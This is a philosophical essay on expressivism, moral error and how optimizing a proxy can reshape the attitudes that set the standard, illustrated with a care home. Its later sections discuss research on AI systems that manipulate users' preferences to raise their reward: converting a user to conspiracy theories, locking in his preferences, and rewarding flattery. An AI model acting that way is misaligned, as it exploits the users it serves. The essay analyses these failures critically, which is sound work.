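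Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice in people who disagree and have to live together. The opposite vice is a complete lack of confidence in one's convictions, and Lenman admits he is pretty smug about the wrongness of torture. He thinks the virtue between them requires reciprocity, so I shouldn't demand that you be more open to persuasion than I am. An expressivist can follow that rule as well as anyone.

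Lenman uses the Others, imaginary clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose morals are alien and perhaps horrible, to consider disagreements that no conversation could settle. He sees little point in calling them wrong, because he thinks moral talk is for working out how to live with one another, and we don't have to live with the Others. Gamester asks what we should say if they came to Earth. The care home case raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since Edith and her daughter are already family.

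Lenman's second argument, which doesn't depend on distance, is that moral truth as expressivists understand it isn't objective enough for anyone to be cut off from it in the way Egan imagines. He draws on an exchange between Street and Gibbard. Street argued that if quasi-realists speak of values as independent of our attitudes, her evolutionary objection to realism applies to them too. Gibbard answered that quasi-realists need to imitate only a "tempered" realism. A tempered realist has standards for when to trust a value judgment, but she doesn't treat it as a reading of separate facts. On this view, quasi-realists don't need the thought Egan says they lack. The position is consistent, but it leaves realists able to say something about themselves that expressivists can't.

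Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who defend a "modest" quasi-realism, argue that a person may rationally keep her opinion when someone equally capable disagrees, so it isn't smug to prefer it. Gamester replies that even if she may keep it, she should allow that the other person could be right, which she can't do when the disagreement is fundamental. Horgan and Timmons also suggest that the thought that one could be fundamentally mistaken belongs to metaethics, so a theory of ordinary moral talk can leave it out. But someone who fears that she has wasted her life on the wrong things and could never come to see it isn't obviously doing metaethics. Bex-Priestley, too, counts claims like "if this judgment of mine is stable, then it is true" as ordinary moral claims.

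### Doubt as partial commitment

All these replies leave step 1 of Egan's argument unchallenged, but that step creates another problem for expressivists. If wondering whether something is wrong always means wondering what an improved person would think of it, expressivists seem committed to an ideal observer theory like Firth's, which they may have wanted to reject. Bex-Priestley answers that the best observers would believe what is true, but that their believing it needn't be what makes it true.

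Beddor rejects step 1. He has Ava, the student who wrote the paper on eating meat, say that her belief might be mistaken even if it survived idealization. On Blackburn's account, this means that her belief might not survive even if it would, which is a contradiction. Beddor instead takes her to be expressing some confidence that eating meat isn't wrong, on the supposition that her belief would survive.

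Suppose Ava thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her belief that eating meat is wrong would survive every improvement. Assuming it would, she is 95 percent sure that eating meat is wrong, and assuming it wouldn't, she is 50 percent sure. Overall she is 86 percent sure, which leaves a 14 percent chance that she is mistaken. Ten of those 14 points come from the case in which her belief wouldn't survive. The other four come from the case in which it would survive and is still mistaken, and on Blackburn's account they have to be zero.

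Beddor understands moral confidence as a degree of planning. On this view, the four points mean that, supposing Ava would still disapprove after every improvement, she isn't fully committed to blaming people who eat meat. This seems possible, since people can think a question through and remain slightly torn. If Beddor is right, Bex-Priestley's conclusion applies only to expressivists who explain doubt as Blackburn does.

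An expressivist who has no doubts left can't say "I'm rationally certain that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken". But a similar claim about the weather sounds just as odd, so the problem isn't specific to expressivism. A more serious worry is that degrees of planning may not measure confidence, as the case of the listless Ava suggested. If they don't, Beddor's solution would need a better account of moral confidence.

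### When neither side is mistaken

Gamester keeps the link between error and instability but changes whose improvements matter. He defines a person's improvement set as all the outlooks she could reach through a series of changes, each an improvement by her standards at the time. The set favors a judgment if, from every outlook in it, she has already reached or could still reach a point after which she would never give that judgment up. A simple theory would say that her judgment is correct if her own set favors it, but that theory has the asymmetry Egan objects to.

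To remove it, Gamester adds the improvement sets of other reasonable people. He considers an outlook reasonable if it is no worse than his by his own standards. Since he may be wrong about which outlooks qualify, the theory counts those he would consider reasonable after successful inquiry. A judgment is determinately correct only if the improvement sets of all these outlooks, taken together, favor it. If two reasonable outlooks favor opposite judgments, it is indeterminate which is correct.

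He compares this with touching someone's shoulder. A light tap is clearly permissible and a punch clearly isn't, but for some degrees of force in between, no further information would settle whether the touch is permissible. Similarly, if the daughter condemns the armchair, her mother defends it, and both outlooks are reasonable, there may be no further information that would settle whether it is a poor way to live.

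This removes the arbitrary guarantee, because neither woman's judgment counts as correct just because it is hers. But it may leave too many questions unanswered. Gamester replies that fundamental disagreements may be uncommon. He thinks that people who defend eating meat, for example, could change their minds if they were better informed or more sensitive, and he says he would be less confident of his own view if he didn't think so.

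He also allows that an expressivist can doubt expressivism, and so worry that even her most thoroughly improved judgment is wrong. The daughter can't be certain that expressivism is true, and if there are facts about value independent of everyone's attitudes, her best efforts may miss them. The thought is coherent, though it is strange that she has to suppose her theory of ethics false to have it. Gamester thinks that, assuming expressivism is true, it is an advantage to rule the thought out, because taking it seriously would undermine ordinary inquiry.

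### What the contented residents can think

Edith, in the case of informed contentment, can wonder whether she gave up the choir too soon. We have stipulated that no improvement would get her out of the armchair, but she doesn't know this. So if she is an expressivist, she can still sensibly have ordinary doubts about her life, even though they would come to nothing.

On Blackburn's account, she can't go further and think that perhaps she is wasting her old age even though nothing she would accept as an improvement would ever change her mind. On Beddor's account she can, but only if she is still slightly drawn to a livelier plan than staying in her armchair.

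Her daughter can call such a life a failure on Blackburn's and Beddor's accounts. On Gamester's, the daughter first has to ask whether her mother's outlook is worse than her own. She may find nothing wrong with it except her mother's conclusion. In that case, if they would still disagree after further inquiry, there is no determinate answer to whether the home has failed.

A community whose values have settled around a proxy may be different. A town might have rated its care homes for so long that people think a high score is what makes a home good. They call someone wise if she predicts scores accurately, and they regard a longing for gardens as a sign of confusion. Everything they would count as an improvement makes them better at predicting scores, so their approval of high-scoring homes is stable.

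An outsider who admires imagination and sympathy can fault the town's outlook for leaving them out. On Gamester's theory, she can say that the town is mistaken as long as further inquiry wouldn't lead her to consider its outlook reasonable. The townspeople would reject her standards, but she can reply that they do so because they lack imagination and sympathy.

The townspeople can think that their grandparents were wrong about care homes, or that their grandchildren will be. But on Blackburn's account, a woman who shares her neighbors' values cannot think that they are fundamentally mistaken, because if their judgment about high scores is false, hers is too. The immunity that Egan found in one person therefore extends to everyone who agrees with her, and nobody in the town can think that they have all gone wrong beyond correction.

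They are less stuck if some of them still admire something besides accurate prediction. If the woman also values imagination, she may try to picture an afternoon in a garden and find that she wants one, in which case her approval of high-scoring homes was never stable. Lenman conjectures that fundamental disagreements between people are rare, because even those who disagree deeply agree about much else. If he is right, few real towns are as stuck as this one.

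### What a realist can add

If the woman were a realist, she could say that there is a fact about how old people should live, and that the whole town may be wrong about it without ever being able to find out. This would make sense whether or not she was slightly torn, and she could think it without doubting her own theory.

But it wouldn't help her find the error. She would examine her values as an expressivist would, and we have supposed that nothing she would count as an improvement would change her mind. Gamester notes that a realist may also claim an intuition that detects facts about value, though he finds this dubious. Even if she had such an intuition, it would reveal a fundamental error only if she trusted it over her present judgment. If she would count doing so as an improvement, her judgment wasn't stable, and an expressivist could have doubted it too. Otherwise, she would dismiss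 the intuition as confusion, as the town dismisses the longing for gardens.

The realist's thought could still lead her to ask the town to keep one home that nobody thinks well of, in case they are all wrong. An expressivist could also support this, because she doesn't know that her own judgment is stable, and seeing a home run differently might change her mind. Their reasons would support different choices only if they both knew that nothing would ever change their minds. The realist could then still defend keeping the home as a precaution, while an expressivist who followed Blackburn could not. But the realist would be asking the town to pay for a home that, as far as anyone there could ever tell, was worse than the others.

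## When optimization changes the attitudes that set the standard

The town that values high scores had formed its values before the outsider arrived. But raising a score can change people's values, as it did in the reshaping case. If what is good for the residents depends on their attitudes, the home's program may have changed the standard as well as the score. An anti-realist then has to decide which attitudes count before she can say whether the proxy failed.

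Some properties change when people's responses change. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* gives the example of sweetness. Brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different. But hardly anyone accepts that torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong if our moral feelings were different. Even children draw a similar distinction. They tend to say that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher permits. If the program improved the residents' lives just by getting them to want less, then how good a life is would depend on people's responses, as sweetness does, more than most people think.

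An account that ties value to attitudes can take at least three forms here:

- On the time-of-outcome reading, we judge each outcome by the attitudes people have when it occurs.
- On the rigid reading, we judge every outcome, including future ones, by the attitudes people have now.
- On an idealized reading, we start from either set of attitudes and judge by an idealized version of it.

### One program, different verdicts

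Suppose the residents lived in a home with a garden two years ago and now live in a quiet home with a sedative and a television. The table shows how they would rate each home, from 0 to 10, by their attitudes before and after the program.

| | Garden home | Quiet home |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes before the program | 8 | 3 |
| Attitudes after the program | 4 | 9 |

On the time-of-outcome reading, things have gotten slightly better, because we compare the 8 the residents used to give the garden home with the 9 they now give the quiet one. The rating falls from 8 to 3 if we apply the earlier attitudes to both homes, and rises from 4 to 9 if we apply the later attitudes to both.

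The time-of-outcome reading also requires a common scale for attitudes at different times, because it compares the old 8 with the new 9. When we apply one set of attitudes to both homes, we only need to know which home the residents rank higher. If the residents used to give high marks sparingly, their old 8 might have expressed more approval than a 9 does now, and the program would then have made things worse.

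Idealizing the residents still leaves a choice between the two sets of attitudes. Suppose information would change the earlier ratings to 7 and 4 and the later ones to 6 and 8. The verdicts would still conflict, and would agree only if information reversed one of the rankings.

### Lewis on the rigid reading

Lewis defined values, roughly, as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and he asked who "we" are. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes a problem similar to the one about ideal observers. If people's dispositions differ, either nothing is a value or each group has its own values. The same problem can arise within one person's life, as the example of the reshaped residents shows.

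The rigid reading avoids this by fixing the standard to the dispositions we actually have now. On this reading, Edith could have said before the program, "Even if the home trained us to want only television, that wouldn't be a good life." What she would want after the training doesn't affect this judgment, because she is judging that life by the standard she has when she speaks.

Lewis saw a problem with the rigid reading. He imagined that we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze above all else. On the rigid reading, we can say that these still wouldn't have been values, since we are not in fact disposed to value them. But people who did value them could use the word "value" in the same way, and could say that our values would be worthless even if everyone came to share them. Lewis thought the rigid reading made the worry harder to express but did not remove it.

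In the care home, the people with different attitudes are the same residents two years later. Edith can now say that the quiet home is good and would still be good if she came to long for the garden. On the rigid reading, the speaker's current attitudes set the standard, whatever they are, so a speaker can truly call the program bad only if she has the earlier attitudes. Edith's earlier and later statements don't conflict, just as under simple subjectivism.

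*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* proposes that moral properties are "response-enabled". On this view, our feelings are not part of what makes torture wrong, so it would still be wrong if they changed. But our emotional responses pick out which facts make acts wrong, because those facts have nothing else in common that would single them out. People with other responses would presumably pick out other facts, so Lewis's worry seems to return.

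### Blackburn on kicking dogs

Blackburn reaches the same verdict without defining value in terms of anyone's dispositions. *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) reconstructs his argument using the sentence "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it". Blackburn takes this to mean that if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong. He treats that conditional as a moral claim, writing that "talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". Accepting the conditional would let people's approval settle whether they may kick dogs. Blackburn finds this repugnant, so he rejects it, just as he would reject "If we approved of kicking dogs, it would be right".

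Edith's daughter can reason about the program in the same way. When she imagines everyone approving of the sedative, she imagines a home full of drugged people and a public that doesn't mind, and she disapproves of both. She judges the public's changed attitudes by the attitudes she has now.

Some critics think that the sentence about kicking dogs also has a meaning outside ethics, and that expressivists have to accept it in that sense. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, adds that when most people say morality is independent of our attitudes, they take themselves to be saying what morality is rather than making a moral claim. If Blackburn is right, they have misunderstood their own words, and he needs to explain why. Sun imagines a catastrophe that changes a group's moral views on everything. If they took their new views seriously, we would expect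 them to still think that right and wrong don't depend on their opinions. This is hard to explain if that thought was one of the moral views that changed.

Berker objects to an earlier step. Suppose an act is required because it maximizes happiness. It may then be true that if the act weren't required, it wouldn't maximize happiness. But it doesn't maximize happiness *because* it is required. So a "because" claim differs in meaning from the matching conditional, and Blackburn has explained only the conditional. Berker thinks expressivists can fill this gap. The gap matters less for the care home, where the owners mainly need to know whether sedation would be acceptable if the residents came to approve of it, which is a question about a conditional.

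### Whether the present attitudes deserve their privilege

On Blackburn's view, but not on the rigid reading, the earlier and later residents really disagree. But Edith's verdict still depends on the attitudes she has when she gives it, and Michael Smith argues that this makes such verdicts arbitrary.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the symposium where Lewis presented his theory, Smith (1989) compares his concern for justice with his dislike of people who constantly grin. He would readily give up the dislike if someone gave him a way to do it and a motive. He can't take the same attitude to his concern for justice, and one explanation is that he dislikes the person he would be without it. But if he cared only about himself, he might equally dislike the person he is now, and this symmetry makes both dislikes look peculiar. Smith concludes that moral disapproval makes sense only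 if reason requires moral concern, so that people who lack it are making a mistake.

Smith quotes Blackburn, who calls a proof that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy" and doesn't expect to find one. In *An Ethical Dialogue*, when asked who is to say what is right, Blackburn's quasi-realist answers "we are!" If people disagree about how much to give to charity, someone who says each side has its own truth hasn't told us how much to give.

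This gives the earlier residents nothing that their reshaped selves would have to accept. But Blackburn doesn't favor present attitudes just because they are present. The daughter has to start from her present values, which may include respect for experience. If they do, she can trust the opinion of old age she will have at eighty more than her present one. She would not extend this trust to an opinion that a sedative gave her. A rigid reading that used only her present likes and dislikes would leave no room for this distinction. Lewis's version leaves some, because it depends on what she would be disposed to value after imagining her options fully.

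### Rewards that an AI system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an AI system does, based on how a person evaluates it. In their model, this function changes with the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change, whereas AI developers usually assume that each person has one fixed reward function. If no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the designers have to choose which of those functions count.

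One of their examples is Bob, whom an AI system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. At first he wants the system never to show him the theories, but if it turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want it to always show them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure changes him, and he rates each later one at 100. The running total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three.

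Maximizing "real-time reward", which uses Bob's evaluation at each moment (the time-of-outcome reading), therefore favors converting him if the system plans at least three steps ahead. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues argued that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time were implicitly using this standard. Maximizing "final reward", which uses Bob's last evaluation to judge everything before it, favors converting him even if the system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compared final reward with training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

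"Initial reward", the formal counterpart of the rigid reading, scores everything by the evaluations Bob starts with. It protects him if he starts out wanting no conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, the best policy by this standard keeps him one and converts him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may only repeat the preference the system has preserved.

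Even a system judged by a person's initial attitudes can gain by changing them, as another example, adapted from Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it and rate each further step at −10. To maximize his initial reward, the system would push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his attitudes in the course of satisfying his initial ones.

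Making a system plan less far ahead is not a general remedy. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This resembles the requirement that all of a person's admissible idealizations agree. But it also counts attitudes that only manipulation would produce, and in Bob's case it rules out everything except leaving him alone. They conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are deliberately small, so they show that these failures can occur but not how often they would.

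### Value capture

A metric can also change people's values when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes a vacation that a relative of Nguyen's took with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen calls this "value capture", which happens when someone adopts a value from outside without adapting it to her own situation, and it comes to dominate her decisions in some part of life. A woman who counts her steps but regularly asks whether she feels healthier has not been captured, because she would stop counting if it no longer helped.

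Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. Before the ranking appeared, the schools had different missions, such as legal research or serving the local community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that the ranking came to dominate most applicants' choices. Many schools then gave up their missions to protect their rank.

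A dean who did this may have kept her old values and responded to pressure. In that case, the ranking failed as a proxy by her own standard. But many applicants came to care about attending the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Judged by their new attitudes, getting in was a success even if another school would have suited them better.

Nguyen finds it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with this. People often consent to it, and many buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation. He doesn't object that the value comes from outside, since we get most of our values from other people. He argues instead that we need to tailor our values to ourselves. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he says that we try out a value, notice whether it leaves us engaged or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes and was miserable. He then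 started looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he came home restored and happy.

Someone who adopts a metric as it stands misses out on these adjustments. Nguyen doubts that better metrics would help. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere so they can compare and combine results, which they couldn't do if everyone could adjust the measures. He doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since the clarity and motivation it provides may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks.

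This argument doesn't need realism. Nguyen says that tailored values help people flourish. For readers who distrust that word, he says instead that values people adjust in light of their experience are more likely to give them an interested and emotionally positive life. A subjectivist can accept this as a reason for anyone who wants such a life, and an expressivist can accept it if she favors such lives. But the argument does need some attitude that the metric has not replaced. For example, an applicant who still hates being bored can discover that the top-ranked school was a mistake for her.

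Nguyen's argument has less force against people who are happily captured. Nguyen acknowledges that they can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessman who lives for money. If such a man is never bored, his feelings give him no reason to adjust his values, though he may be missing something he would enjoy more. The reshaped residents differ because the sedative may have dulled the boredom that would otherwise have shown them that their new values suited them badly. To use Nguyen's argument against the program, we would have to consider how the residents would feel without the sedative, which is already a form of idealization.

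### Education and other welcome changes

Suppose a school teaches a boy who loves football to love reading. Before, he would have rated an afternoon of football at 8 and an afternoon in the library at 3. Afterward he rates them at 4 and 9. These are the same numbers as in the care home, so we can't use the ratings alone to approve of the school and condemn the program. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. If we keep his numbers but tell a different story about them, the influence can seem desirable.

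Both the school and the program count as good on the time-of-outcome reading but bad by the earlier ratings. If we allowed a change only if it was rated well both before and after, we would have to forbid both. Relying on earlier ratings can also cause problems in therapy. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps maximizing what he wanted then, it may encourage those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

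To tell these cases apart, we need to consider people's attitudes to how a change comes about. A woman who signs up for a poetry class may not enjoy poetry yet, but she wants to learn to. Her later enjoyment is a success by her present attitudes. The residents had no such wish before the program, and it would have appalled them. The rigid reading can therefore allow for welcome changes if present attitudes include attitudes to change itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such attitudes to their model, which can represent them only indirectly.

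The boy may have no wish to learn, so someone else's attitudes have to count in his case. Blackburn could say that he approves of the school because it gives the boy more to enjoy and leaves him free to go back to football. Nguyen suspects that the friend who taught him to love jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued exactly what she did in it. Good teaching leaves room for the pupil to disagree with the teacher, whereas the home's program would have failed if the residents had started asking for the garden again.

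The manager could reply that this only expresses our preference for open minds. That is true, and people who admired obedience might prefer his program to the school. The program could also change the residents' attitudes toward being changed, so if the owners want to know whether the residents accept it, they have to ask before it starts.

Even an instruction given in advance may not settle which attitudes should set the standard. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant had soothed her worries about her health because contented users are easier to satisfy, she could reasonably want it to follow her first instruction. But if she had tried the diet for a year and found that it made her miserable, her later request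 would reflect something she didn't know when she gave the first instruction.
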